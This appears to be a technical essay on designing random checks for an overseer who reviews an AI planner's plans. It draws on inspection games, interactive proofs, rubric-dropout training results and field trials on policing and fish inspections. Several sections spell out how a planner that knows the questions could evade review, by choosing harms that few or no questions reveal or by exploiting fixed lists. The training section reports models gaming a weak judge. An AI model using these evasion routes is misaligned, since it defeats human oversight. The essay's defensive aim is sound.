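A planner that knows the questions in advance can search for a plan that passes them. The overseer can prevent this by waiting until the planner has submitted a plan it can no longer change, then drawing questions at random from the question pool and putting them to the honest reporter. The overseer can also ask follow-up questions, which depend on the answers so far. These help less than one might expect, unless the overseer chooses them at random or a harmful plan inevitably leads to a suspicious answer.

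### Drawing the questions after the plan is fixed

Suppose a plan would cause a harm that a share *p* of the questions in the pool would reveal. One random question misses the harm with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent random questions all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. To hold this risk to *d*, the overseer needs a *k* for which (1 − *p*)^*k* is at most *d*. Since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, taking logarithms gives

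*k* ≈ ln(1/*d*) / *p*

With *p* = 1% and *d* = 1%, that is about 461 questions. This number does not depend on how many plans the planner considered, because the overseer draws the questions after the planner has chosen one plan, and the draw is independent of how the planner chose it.

Now suppose the overseer draws the questions once, before the search, and keeps them as a fixed list. The planner then considers *N* harmful plans, each of which a share *p* of the pool would reveal. Any one of them gets past the list with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one does is at most *N* times that. To hold this chance to *d*, the overseer needs

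*k* ≈ (ln *N* + ln(1/*d*)) / *p*

For a search of a billion plans, with *p* and *d* still at 1%, the list needs about 2,533 questions. A list of 461 would let through nearly 10 million of them.

The fixed list is about five and a half times as long, but it can be reused. It also grows slowly, since searching 100 times as many plans adds only another 461 questions. But this calculation assumes that the planner generates its candidates without regard to the list. A planner that has read the list can look for a harm that none of the questions on it reveal, and a longer list doesn't prevent this as long as such a harm exists. If the pool holds 100,000 questions and 1,000 of them would reveal a given harm, the overseer could have left all 1,000 off the list. Only a list of more than 99,000 questions would be certain to include one of them.

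The formula covers a planner that has read the list if *N* counts every plan the planner could write, because a list that catches all of those plans leaves none that could get past it. But for a planner that could write 10²⁰⁰⁰ different plans, the formula gives about 461,000 questions, several times as many as the whole pool contains.

### Harms that few questions reveal

Drawing the questions after the plan is fixed stops the search from exploiting the draw, but the search can still affect *p*. A planner that knows the pool can work out how many questions would reveal each harm. If it is trying to get a harmful plan through, it will choose the harm with the smallest *p*.

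| Share of the pool that reveals the harm | Chance that 461 random questions miss it | Questions needed to cut that chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 461 |
| 0.1% | 63% | 4,605 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 46,052 |
| 0 | 100% | no number is enough |

(These figures treat the draws as independent. An overseer who never repeats a question does somewhat better, especially in a small pool.)

The overseer can make some questions more likely to be drawn than others. Suppose a pool has 1,000 questions on ten topics, with 500 about money and only one about groundwater. If the overseer draws from the whole pool, a harm that only the groundwater question reveals has *p* = 0.1%. If the overseer picks a topic at random and then a question within it, *p* rises to 10%, and 44 draws reduce the risk of missing the harm to 1%. But a harm that only one of the money questions reveals now has *p* = 0.02% instead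 of 0.1%. Reweighting makes some harms easier to catch and others harder, so the overseer has to know which harms have few questions. Adding questions that can reveal the same harm in different ways, such as questions about water chemistry and dead fish for a polluted river, raises *p* with less guesswork.

A harm that no question in the pool covers has *p* = 0, however the questions are drawn. If nobody had put a question about bombs in the pool, an overseer asking random questions would have approved the fusion generator, just as one using a fixed list would. Random drawing lets an overseer use a pool too large to ask in full, but people still have to write the questions or find another way to generate them.

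### When is a harmful plan worth the risk?

Random questions can also change which plan the planner submits. Suppose there are 100 kinds of harm, each revealed by exactly one question, and the overseer asks 10 of the 100 questions at random. A plan with one of these harms is worth 100 to the planner if it passes and nothing if it is rejected. It passes 90% of the time, so its expected value is 90. A planner that maximizes expected value therefore submits a harmless plan if the best one available is worth 95, but submits the harmful plan if the best harmless one is worth 85.

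If the planner knew the overseer's fixed list of 10 questions, it would choose one of the other 90 kinds of harm and get the full 100 instead of accepting the harmless plan worth 95. Drawing the questions at random removes the harm in that case, without the overseer asking more questions.

The overseer would have to reject the harmful plan more than 15% of the time to make it less attractive than the harmless plan worth 85, which takes 16 questions. If the best harmless plan is worth only 50, it takes 51 questions. This kind of deterrence therefore takes more questions when the harm is what makes the plan valuable than when a harmless plan is almost as good.

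The example depends on the planner losing the whole value of a plan when it is rejected. If the planner could submit the harmless plan worth 95 after a rejection, trying the harmful plan first would be worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 95 = 99.5, and the planner would always try it. Rejection deters the planner only if it leaves the planner worse off than submitting the harmless plan first. If rejection rules out resubmission and the overseer can add a penalty of more than 50 for a harmful plan, even the harmless plan worth 85 becomes a better choice than the harmful one. The planner's objective must count the penalty as a loss.

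The plan also contains only one harm. Under the pass rule, a plan is rejected if it gets a single bad answer, so a plan with several harms is much more likely to be rejected. A plan with two kinds of harm passes 81% of the time, one with five passes 58%, and one with ten passes 33%. Random questions are therefore better at stopping plans that do many kinds of harm than plans that do only one.

### Inspection games

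Game theorists study this kind of choice as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone else, the inspectee, is following the rules. *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), traces the field to arms control in the 1960s and covers later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

No predictable pattern of inspections is stable in an inspection game. An inspector who expects compliance would rather save the inspection, and an inspectee who expects no inspection would rather break the rules, so both do best by acting at random. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives formulas for the optimal probabilities when an inspector has to spread a number of inspections over a longer series of periods, and an inspection always detects a violation in the same period.

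His formulas are easy to check in the smallest case, which has two days, one inspection and one possible violation. The inspectee gains 1 if the violation succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. The inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/3, and on the second day otherwise. An inspectee who violates on the first day then gains 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 on average. One who waits gains 1 if the inspector has used up the inspection, which happens a third of the time, and otherwise complies and gains nothing. That also averages 1/3, so the inspectee can't do better by choosing one day over the other. If the inspector always inspected on the same day, the inspectee could violate on the other day and gain 1 for certain.

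Von Stengel finds that an inspector does better by committing to the random schedule and announcing its odds, which he calls *inspector leadership*. This works because the inspectee then acts legally as long as any inspections remain. In the two-day example, the inspectee complies on the first day and violates on the second only if the inspector has no inspection left.

An overseer can likewise publish its pool of questions and how it draws from them, since only the draw has to stay unknown until the plan is fixed. In *Audit Games*, Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013) apply the same principle to a hospital that audits its employees' access to patient records. The hospital commits to a probability of auditing each target, and the employee, knowing these probabilities, picks the target with the highest expected gain. Blocki and colleagues compare this with cryptography, where a method should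 remain secure even if everyone knows how it works.

Their model has one audit for *n* targets, and *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends it to several audits, which is closer to an overseer with 10 questions for 100 kinds of harm. If an attack on target *i* is worth *u*ᵢ when nobody audits it and *c*ᵢ when somebody does, and the hospital audits it with probability *p*ᵢ and fines a violator *x*, the employee expects to gain

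*p*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − *x*) + (1 − *p*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ

The hospital usually does best by auditing some targets more than others. In the solution that Blocki and colleagues analyse, each target gets either no audits or just enough to make it no more attractive than the one the employee chooses.

Suppose that, of the 100 kinds of harm, half are worth 100 each to the planner and half are worth 50. If the overseer spreads 10 questions evenly, the best harmful plan has an expected value of 90. If the overseer draws all 10 from the questions about the more valuable harms, each of those questions comes up 20% of the time, and the best harmful plan is worth 80. The less valuable harms go unchecked, but at 50 they are not worth choosing. A planner with a harmless plan worth 85 would now submit it. But the overseer has to know what each harm is worth to the planner, and a wrong estimate leaves some harms with no questions.

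### When a known list deters more

Keeping the questions secret isn't always best. Lazear (2004), in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether police should tell drivers which roads they are patrolling. Suppose *G* police officers can each watch one of *Z* miles of road. A driver gains *V* from speeding on each mile, and the fine is *K*. If the officers' positions are secret, the expected fine for speeding on any mile is *KG*/*Z*. Drivers obey the limit everywhere if this is more than *V*, and speed everywhere if it is less.

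If 10 officers each patrol one mile of a 100-mile road and speeding is worth 1 per mile to drivers, a fine of 20 gives an expected fine of 2 per mile, so keeping the officers' positions secret prevents all speeding. A fine of 5 gives an expected fine of only 0.5, so secrecy prevents none, whereas announcing the positions would keep drivers within the limit on the 10 patrolled miles. Lazear applies the same reasoning to exams. Students who find learning easy study everything if any of it might come up, while students who find it hard may give up unless they know what the exam will cover.

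The argument only partly applies to an overseer. A driver decides whether to speed on each mile separately, and would have sped on the other 90 miles anyway. But a planner that needs to cause only one kind of harm will respond to an announced list by switching to a harm that isn't on it. The list then helps only if the harms it covers are worse than the ones the planner switches to.

This is a reason to combine fixed and random questions. Lazear's fuller model allows for this, and he mentions that on the Fourth of July weekend in 2004, the California Highway Patrol announced it was singling out 250 miles of Interstate 80 for drunk-driving checks. In the example with 100 kinds of harm, an overseer could always ask about the 4 gravest and draw the other 6 questions from the remaining 96. Plans that cause any of the 4 gravest harms would then never pass. A plan that causes one of the other harms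 would have a 6.25% chance of rejection instead of 10%, so it would be worth 93.75 on average, and the planner would still prefer the harmless plan worth 95.

All of these models also assume that the inspectee weighs the risk of an inspection. If a planner's objective doesn't include passing the review, the odds of an inspection won't change its plan, even if the plan causes a blackout as a side effect. The overseer still detects the harm as often as before, but doesn't deter it.

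### Follow-up questions and the all-reassuring path

Choosing each question based on earlier answers seems clearly better than reading from a list. Suppose, though, that the overseer uses a deterministic rule to choose each question this way. Every question is yes-or-no, with one reassuring answer and one suspicious answer, and the overseer rejects the plan at the first suspicious answer.

The overseer asks the same first question about every plan. If the answer is reassuring, the second question is also the same for every plan, and so on. A plan passes only if every answer is reassuring, so all passing plans go through the same sequence of questions, called the *all-reassuring path*. The rule may contain thousands of other questions, but they come up only after a suspicious answer, when the overseer has already rejected the plan. For the planner, the whole rule is therefore equivalent to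 a fixed list of the questions on that path.

Follow-ups start to matter when a suspicious answer leads to more questions instead of rejection. In the SmartVault example, the overseer could ask, "Will the building draw more current than it does now?" Rejecting every plan that gets a "Yes" would be wasteful, because many of them are harmless. The overseer can instead follow a "Yes" with "Will anyone else lose power?", which separates the plan that blacks out the clinic from the harmless ones. The harmful plan needs the extra current to power the locks, so it triggers the follow-up. If it could do the same harm without a suspicious first answer, the overseer would never ask the second question.

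The overseer could have put both questions on a fixed list. Follow-ups save time, and research on *property testing* shows how much they can save. This field studies algorithms that inspect a small part of a large object to decide whether it has some property or is far from having it. The object doesn't change during the test and the answers are true, as with a submitted plan and an honest reporter. Canonne and Gur (2017) explain in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing* that a fixed set of at most 2^*q* − 1 questions can replace any procedure that asks *q* yes-or-no questions in sequence.

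*Testing of Index-Invariant Properties in the Huge Object Model* (2022) proves a version of this by listing every question the procedure might ask. There is one possible first question, two possible second questions, four possible third questions, and so on, for a total of 2^*q* − 1 when the procedure asks *q* questions. Ten questions asked in sequence can therefore be as effective as a list of up to 1,023, and twenty as effective as a list of over a million.

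The saving is often far smaller than that maximum. Canonne and Gur note that follow-ups don't help at all for some properties, and that in one standard way of representing networks they reduce the number of questions from *q*² to *q* at best, up to a constant factor. But their main example shows a very large saving. Each of the *n* entries in a list points to another entry, and the tester has to start at a given entry, follow the pointers *k* times and check whether the number reached is even. A tester who can read each entry before choosing the next needs only *k* + 1 lookups. One who has to choose every lookup in advance doesn't know which entries the pointers will lead to. Canonne and Gur build a testing problem from this idea in which removing just one round of follow-ups raises the number of questions from roughly *k* to a number proportional to *n*.

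Plans can contain trails that an overseer can follow. Suppose a plan involves 1,000 payments between companies, and 200 of them lead, through at most five steps, to an official who takes a bribe. Only the last payment names the official. An overseer who asks about random payments has a 1 in 1,000 chance with each question of finding the one that names the official. An overseer who picks a random payment and traces the money to its end has a 1 in 5 chance. Tracing 21 random payments, which takes at most 105 questions, misses the bribe less than 1% of the time.

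The random start matters because if the overseer always traced the same 21 payments, a planner that knew this could keep those clean and route the bribe through the others. This example involves open questions with many acceptable answers, so plans that pass don't all face the same sequence of questions. But under a deterministic rule, the planner can still work out which sequence a given plan would face and discard the plans that fail.

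A money trail is less of an obstacle for an overseer with an honest reporter than for a human auditor, because the overseer can ask directly who ends up with the money. Follow-up questions help most when the overseer doesn't know enough to ask about the end of the trail but would recognize something odd along the way.

### What interactive proofs add

Complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, has a result about predictable questioning in *interactive proofs*. In an interactive proof, a *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* with limited time that a statement is true. The verifier asks questions and then accepts or rejects. Some prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true statement, but the verifier must reject a false one with probability at least 1/2, whatever the prover does. Repeating the procedure *k* times cuts the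 chance of accepting a false statement to at most 1 in 2^*k*.

If the verifier follows a deterministic rule, a conversation lets it check nothing more than a single written proof would. Arora and Barak (2007) prove in *Computational Complexity* that such a verifier can check only the problems in *NP*, the class in which a "yes" answer has a written proof that a computer can check quickly. A completed sudoku is such a proof, since checking it is much easier than finding it. The prover can predict every question, so it can write out an entire accepted conversation in advance and submit it as a single document. This argument closely resembles the all-reassuring path.

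If the verifier chooses its questions at random, the range of problems it can check grows to *PSPACE*, which contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Adi Shamir proved this, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. Researchers widely believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

Arora and Barak illustrate the role of randomness with a woman who claims she can tell Coke from Pepsi. A sceptic pours the two drinks into unmarked cups, decides at random which goes on the left, and asks her which is which. If she can't taste the difference, she has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of being right 50 times in a row, or about one in a quadrillion. If the sceptic used a pattern she knew, she could get every answer right without tasting anything.

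Shamir's result depends on random follow-ups, each of which builds on the last answer. Goldreich (2007) sets out the method in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, starting with a proof that no combination of true and false values satisfies a given logical formula:

1. The verifier turns the formula into an arithmetic expression that is zero for every combination that fails and positive for every combination that works. The prover's claim becomes that the sum over all combinations is zero.
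2. The prover sends a polynomial that is supposed to show how the sum depends on the first variable alone. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total.
3. The verifier picks a random number, puts it in place of the first variable, and asks the prover to justify the value that the polynomial gives there.
4. They repeat this for each variable. At the end there is no sum left, and the verifier can compute the last value directly.

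If the original claim is false, the prover has to send a wrong polynomial to pass the check in step 2. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a random number almost always leaves the prover with another false claim to defend. A formula with 20 variables and 10 clauses of three terms each has about a million combinations of variable values. If the verifier does the arithmetic modulo a prime just above 100 billion, the chance that a false claim gets through 20 random follow-ups is at most about 1 in 500 million. A prover that knew the random numbers in advance could choose wrong polynomials that agree with the right ones at those points.

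As with a published pool, the verifier can reveal its random choices once it has made them, but the prover must not see them earlier. Arora and Barak cite a theorem that a verifier who shows the prover every coin toss can verify the same claims as one who hides them, with at most two extra rounds of messages.

Some risk of error is also unavoidable. A verifier that chooses at random but never accepts a false statement is no more powerful than a deterministic one, because if every possible draw exposed every false statement, the verifier could settle on one draw beforehand. Likewise, an overseer's random questions are better than a fixed list only if some draws would let a harmful plan through.

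### Where the parallel breaks

In an interactive proof, the prover may lie, and it chooses each lie after hearing the question. The verifier's follow-ups catch lies that are inconsistent with each other, so they have nothing to catch if the reporter is honest. Goldreich writes, "If the verifier trusts the prover then no proof is needed." The overseer doesn't trust the planner's choice of plan but does trust the answers, so the theorem that random verifiers can prove more doesn't imply that random questions expose more kinds of harm.

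Another difference is that "No combination satisfies this formula" has an exact meaning, and the verifier's procedure covers every way in which it could be false, while "This plan does no harm" has no such definition.

A *probabilistically checkable proof* is closer to the overseer's situation. The prover writes down the whole proof first, and the verifier then reads a few randomly chosen places in it. The prover can't adapt to the verifier's choices, just as a planner can't revise a plan it has submitted. Goldreich explains that a computer can efficiently rewrite any NP proof in a longer, redundant form, so that the chance of accepting a false statement falls exponentially with the number of bits the verifier reads. A few dozen bits can be enough, even for a very long proof.

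This works because the redundant form guarantees that any attempted proof of a false statement will contain errors in many places, which keeps *p* in the sampling formula large however cleverly the prover writes the proof. Nobody knows how to write plans so that any harm would similarly show up in many places. An ordinary plan can have a single bad consequence that only one question in a hundred thousand would reveal, and a planner that knows the question pool has a strong incentive to choose such a plan.

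## Has unpredictable checking worked where it was tried?

Unpredictable checks did better than predictable ones in an experiment on training language models and in two field trials, one on drunk driving in India and one on illegal fish sales in Chile. Some of the unwanted behaviour continued in all three. The field results depended on how drivers and vendors respond to risk, effort and uncertainty, and an AI planner may respond differently.

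### Dropping criteria at random during training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Minglai Yang and colleagues removed a new random part of each rubric from the reward at every training step, always keeping at least three criteria. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and all 16 were rewarded on the same remaining criteria because training compares their scores with each other. The judge still graded the whole rubric in a single call, so dropout required no extra grading.

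Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts with about 30 criteria each, or science prompts with about 27. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Every 20 steps, Yang and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 hard medical prompts from HealthBench and 368 prompts from ResearchQA, a collection of research questions from many fields. These prompts were outside the training set and had their own rubrics. Two judges graded the answers against every criterion. GPT-4o-mini gave the proxy score, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, gave the reference score.

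The 8B model's control run in medicine dropped nothing. Its reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while its proxy score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. A constant bias in either judge could not cause this pattern, because it would shift all of that judge's scores by the same amount. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

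The table gives the average reference score, in percent, over steps 400 to 600, when the decline was under way.

| | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

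Dropout raised the 8B model's late score by up to 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. It barely changed the best score each run reached, so the benefit came from a slower decline afterwards. In science, the model lost 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 without dropout, 18.0 with 30% dropout and 16.4 with 50%. The difference between no dropout and 50% dropout persisted when Yang and colleagues continued those runs for two full passes through the training data.

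The improvement was mainly a reduction in false credits. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted between 87% and 90% of the criteria for the 8B model, with or without dropout. In medicine, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 48.7% without dropout and 52.3% with 50% dropout. In science, it accepted 46.0% and 53.4% respectively. Without dropout, the model had drifted towards templates of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every answer late in training reached the length limit. An honest reporter would give no false credits, so much of this benefit would not carry over to an overseer who has an honest reporter.

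Yang and colleagues trained nearly every setting only once. The exception was the 4B model in medicine with 50% dropout, which they trained twice. The first run averaged 26.2 and the second 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the single run without dropout. The two runs differed by 3.1 points, more than the gain for the 8B model in medicine. The 7-point gain in science is over twice that difference, and dropout beat the control in 11 of the 12 comparisons in the table and tied in the other. Dropout probably helps, at least in science, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

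### How much to drop, and what to drop together

Yang and colleagues also tried five dropout rates on the 8B model in medicine. The late reference score was 28.7 with 20% of the criteria dropped, 29.2 with 30%, 28.5 with 40%, 30.1 with 50% and 27.7 with 60%, compared with 28.2 with none. They think the score fell at 60% because the few remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of a good answer. That is plausible, but the score at 60% was only half a point below the score with no dropout, which is well within the variation between the two identical 4B runs.

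Giving some criteria more weight did worse than dropping them. A method called POW3R, which puts more weight on the criteria that best separate a group's answers, scored 27.0, the lowest of all. Yang and colleagues suspect that these are often the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

Many rubrics also state the same requirement several times. One rubric, on a common elbow injury in small children, has three criteria about the injury becoming rare after about age five. If training drops each criterion independently half the time, it drops all three only one time in eight. Otherwise, a stock sentence about age still earns credit. *Block dropout* groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears about half the time.

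Block dropout scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher than independent dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. The largest gain came from the 4B model in medicine, where each method had two runs. Block dropout scored 25.1 and then 25.9, while independent dropout scored 26.2 and then 23.1. Yang and colleagues compared the later runs. In the earlier runs, independent dropout scored 1.1 points higher, and block dropout's average across both runs is less than a point higher.

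Overlapping questions can still help an overseer. Duplicates hurt in training because one easy habit satisfied all of them and the judge kept rewarding it. When the answers are true, having several questions that reveal the same harm makes a random draw more likely to include one of them.

### Why dropout cannot find an unlisted harm

The training method rewards an answer according to its *advantage*, which is its score minus the average score of the 16 answers, divided by their standard deviation. Let *w*ₖ be the weight of criterion *k*, and *δ*ₖ the answer's verdict on it (1 or 0) minus the group's average verdict. Before the division, and leaving aside a constant that the division removes, the answer's lead over its group is the sum of *w*ₖ*δ*ₖ over all the criteria that count. If each criterion drops out independently with probability *f*, then

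average lead = (1 − *f*) × lead on the full rubric

variance of the lead = *f*(1 − *f*) × the sum of *w*ₖ²*δ*ₖ²

The first equation holds because each term in the sum is kept with probability 1 − *f*, so dropout shrinks every answer's average lead by the same factor. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant factor, so any effect of dropout must come from the noise in the second equation.

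Suppose half the criteria are dropped at random, and two answers each lead their group by 1 point on the full rubric. The first answer's whole lead comes from satisfying one criterion with a stock phrase, so its lead is 1 half the time and 0 the other half, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second leads by 0.1 on each of ten criteria, so its average lead is also 0.5, but the standard deviation is about 0.16. Training therefore gets a steadier signal from the broadly better answer and may learn the stock phrase more slowly. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not as an established mechanism. The standard deviation used as the divisor also changes with the draw, so the first equation does not prove that the final advantage is the same on average.

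A simpler argument, which still holds after the division, applies to harms that no criterion names. If two answers get the same verdict on every criterion, they get the same score whichever criteria drop out. This is true even if one of them also recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, as long as the rubric never mentions drug interactions. If the dangerous answer leaves out a warning and uses the space for another fact that earns credit, it scores higher, and on average dropout only rescales that advantage. Random draws from a question pool also can't penalize a harm that no question in the pool covers.

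### Drunk-driving checkpoints in Rajasthan

People who break rules also adapt to checks, and economists have measured how. In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) report a randomized trial of roadside alcohol checks covering 223 police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011. Of these stations, 147 ran checkpoints and 76 served as controls, according to *Neighborhood*, the Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy's list of policing studies. Such checks were almost unknown before the trial. Surveyors who spent 925 nights at control stations saw only seven.

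Before the random assignment, each police chief ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. Stations with *fixed* checkpoints used the top-ranked place on the best day of the week whenever they could. Stations with *rotating* checkpoints moved among the three places on random days. Each station planned one to three checks a week, from 7 to 10 in the evening, for one to three months.

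During the crackdown and the 90 days after it, night accidents fell by 17% and night deaths by 25% across all stations with checkpoints, relative to the controls. At stations with rotating checkpoints, accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%, though the evidence for the fall in deaths is weaker (p < 0.08). The effects of fixed checkpoints were much smaller and not statistically significant. The difference between rotating and fixed checkpoints was significant for accidents but not for deaths.

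The 17% and 25% are results for rotating checkpoints alone in the paper's abstract, but averages over both kinds in its body. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economic experiments, lists 29% and 30% for rotating checkpoints. Rotating checkpoints worked better in all of these accounts.

This seems to be because drivers learned to avoid the fixed checkpoints by taking other roads. When police checked more often, they arrested fewer drunk drivers per night at fixed checkpoints, but not at rotating ones. They arrested about 10% more drunk drivers overall at the rotating checkpoints, even though two of the three rotating locations were expected to be worse for catching them, but that difference could be due to chance.

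After the crackdown, the police held one last check at the second-ranked place in each area. At stations with rotating checkpoints, they caught 63% fewer drunk drivers there than at control stations. At stations with fixed checkpoints, they caught 32% fewer, although they had never checked that road before. Only about 60% of the stations carried out this last check. These results go against the idea that drivers simply move to wherever the police are not. Banerjee and colleagues explain them with a model of drivers' beliefs. In the model, drivers who met a checkpoint on the first road suspected that the police were on the second as well. They expected fewer checks on the third road, so they soon went back to driving drunk there.

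We can't tell from the trial how much of the benefit came from surprise and how much from coverage, because rotating stations checked three roads and fixed stations only one. A published timetable for the same three roads would have isolated the effect of surprise, but no station used one. An overseer who replaces a fixed list of questions with random draws from a larger pool makes the same two changes, so the trial is still a fair comparison for that choice. It does not show how much of the benefit would remain if the fixed list were as broad as the pool.

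### Illegal fish in Chile

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, came closer to varying predictability alone. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduce. Vendors sell it at outdoor markets, usually moving between several markets on set days of the week as a group, which the researchers call a *circuit*. In September 2015 they worked with the national fisheries service to assign 83 of 106 circuits to inspections. Inspectors visited 39 of these on a regular weekly schedule. For the other 44, the researchers randomized the day but aimed for the same number of visits per week. Vendors who were caught lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings.

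Vendors would not have admitted to breaking the law, so the researchers hired 29 people to pose as shoppers and try to buy hake. Inspections on an unpredictable schedule made stalls 19.2 percentage points less likely to have hake for sale, compared with circuits that had no inspections or other intervention. Inspections on a predictable schedule made them only 6.0 points less likely, which is not distinguishable from no effect. The difference between the two schedules was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

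The estimate of 19.2 points is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 38, perhaps partly because only 9 circuits had neither inspections nor the information campaign that the researchers tested alongside them. The comparison between 39 predictable and 44 unpredictable circuits does not depend on those 9. Sales also fell by 36 points in the comparison group over the month, so the inspections added to a decline already happening.

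Vendors inspected on a predictable schedule could avoid inspections by choosing where to sell. A given vendor was more likely to sell hake at markets and on weekdays that inspectors had not visited. This part of the evidence is weaker because the fisheries service chose which market in each circuit to visit, partly for practical reasons.

Vendors also found ways to break the rules in front of an inspector. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the price board and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed they had frozen it in August, before the ban. Inspectors tended to accept this claim, but many of these vendors told the disguised shoppers that the fish was actually fresh. By the fourth inspection, almost every vendor who still sold hake was hiding it or calling it frozen.

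For an overseer, the cooler and ice tricks resemble answer errors, because they would fail if an honest reporter said that there is hake in the cooler and that it is fresh. Selling at a different market resembles a coverage gap, because the inspector gets a true answer about the wrong place. Unpredictable visits make it harder to avoid inspection by switching markets, but a better inspector at the same market would not.

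More frequent inspections did not clearly help. Circuits with one visit a week saw a reduction of 16.2 points, and those with two visits a week only 7.0, though the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak suggest that vendors who were visited more often learned more quickly which tricks worked.

A campaign that told consumers about the ban reduced the availability of hake by about 13 points on its own, and shoppers saw no hidden or frozen hake in places that had only the campaign. The campaign worked by making illegal sales less profitable, not by raising the chance of getting caught. The equivalent for a planner would be a task in which harmful plans have little advantage over harmless ones.

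### When a known target works better

Both papers also contain models in which inspectors should concentrate on a place that people can predict. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, a vendor gains *v* from selling hake and pays a fine *Ω* if an inspector finds it. The vendor expects a visit with probability *θ*. By spending *c* on a trick such as the cooler, the vendor can avoid the fine with probability *g* when an inspector comes. The expected profit is

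*v* − *Ωθ* from selling openly, and

*v* − *Ωθ*(1 − *g*) − *c* from selling with the trick.

The vendor chooses the more profitable option, or doesn't sell if both would lose money. In the long run, vendors know the true value of *θ*. With values close to those in the paper's simulations (*v* = 1, *c* = 0.1, *Ω* = 18 and *g* = 0.7), selling with the trick pays whenever *θ* is below 1/6.

Suppose an inspector covers two markets where a vendor sells. If the two visit probabilities can total at most 0.4, an equal split gives each market 0.2, and the vendor stops selling at both. If they can total only 0.3, an equal split gives each 0.15, and the vendor keeps selling at both. Putting the whole 0.3 into one market stops sales there but leaves the other unprotected. In Lazear's model of speeding, it is also better to concentrate patrols when secret ones would deter nobody.

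In simulations that Banerjee and colleagues ran for Rajasthan, the best use of 20 checkpoints over 120 days also depended on what drivers already believed about crackdowns. If drivers expected any crackdown to last about three days, as real drivers apparently did, the best plan was to spread the checkpoints over 100 days and hold 12 of the 20 away from the main road. This reduced drunk driving by 67% in the model. If drivers had long experience of such campaigns and correct beliefs about them, the best plan was a 20-day burst with 90% of the checkpoints on the main road, which reduced drunk driving by 97%. The burst was meant to show as many drivers as possible that a crackdown had begun, and the remaining 10% of checkpoints kept the other roads from becoming safe for drunk drivers.

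These numbers depend heavily on the model. An earlier version of *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Duflo, Banerjee and Keniston, 2019) estimated that the best first campaign would last 82 days instead of 100, and that a campaign for experienced drivers should put 75% of its checkpoints on the main road instead of 90%. Both versions show a contrast between a first campaign and one for experienced drivers.

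Checks can be announced without revealing where they will happen. In the later simulations, telling inexperienced drivers that a crackdown had started, without naming the roads, raised the reduction in drunk driving from 67% to 72%. An overseer can likewise announce a random review without revealing what was selected. Concentrating on known questions is harder to justify, because a planner that needs only one harm can switch to a harm those questions don't cover.

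### Opaque incentives and risk

Economists have also studied hidden tests as a way to keep people from gaming their pay. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak cite Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) as part of a literature suggesting that opaque incentives can reduce gaming and benefit the person who sets them. Risk aversion is one possible reason, as in the following invented example.

A worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks. The boss will toss a coin to decide which task to check, and will pay only for the hours spent on that task. An hour on task A earns 1.1 if A is checked, and an hour on task B earns 1 if B is checked, because A is slightly easier. Ten hours on A earn 11 or nothing, an average of 5.5. Five hours on each earn 5.5 or 5, an average of 5.25. A worker who cares only about average pay therefore spends all ten hours on A, just as they would if the boss had announced a check on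 A.

Suppose instead that the worker dislikes risk and values pay at its square root. The average value is 1.66 for ten hours on A and 2.29 for an even split, so this worker does both tasks. Opacity works here because splitting the effort reduces the worker's risk from the coin toss. The boss has a reason to avoid unnecessary risk, since workers who dislike it may demand higher pay.

A planner that picks the plan with the highest expected score behaves like the first worker. Its designers could make it risk-averse, but an overseer shouldn't assume that they have. The rule for passing can partly substitute for risk aversion. Suppose the worker passes the check only by earning at least 5 on the checked task. Spending all ten hours on A then passes half the time, while splitting them evenly always passes. A worker who cares only about the chance of passing will split the hours, whatever their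 attitude to risk. An overseer gets this benefit by rejecting a plan for a single bad answer, but not by using a rubric that adds up points.

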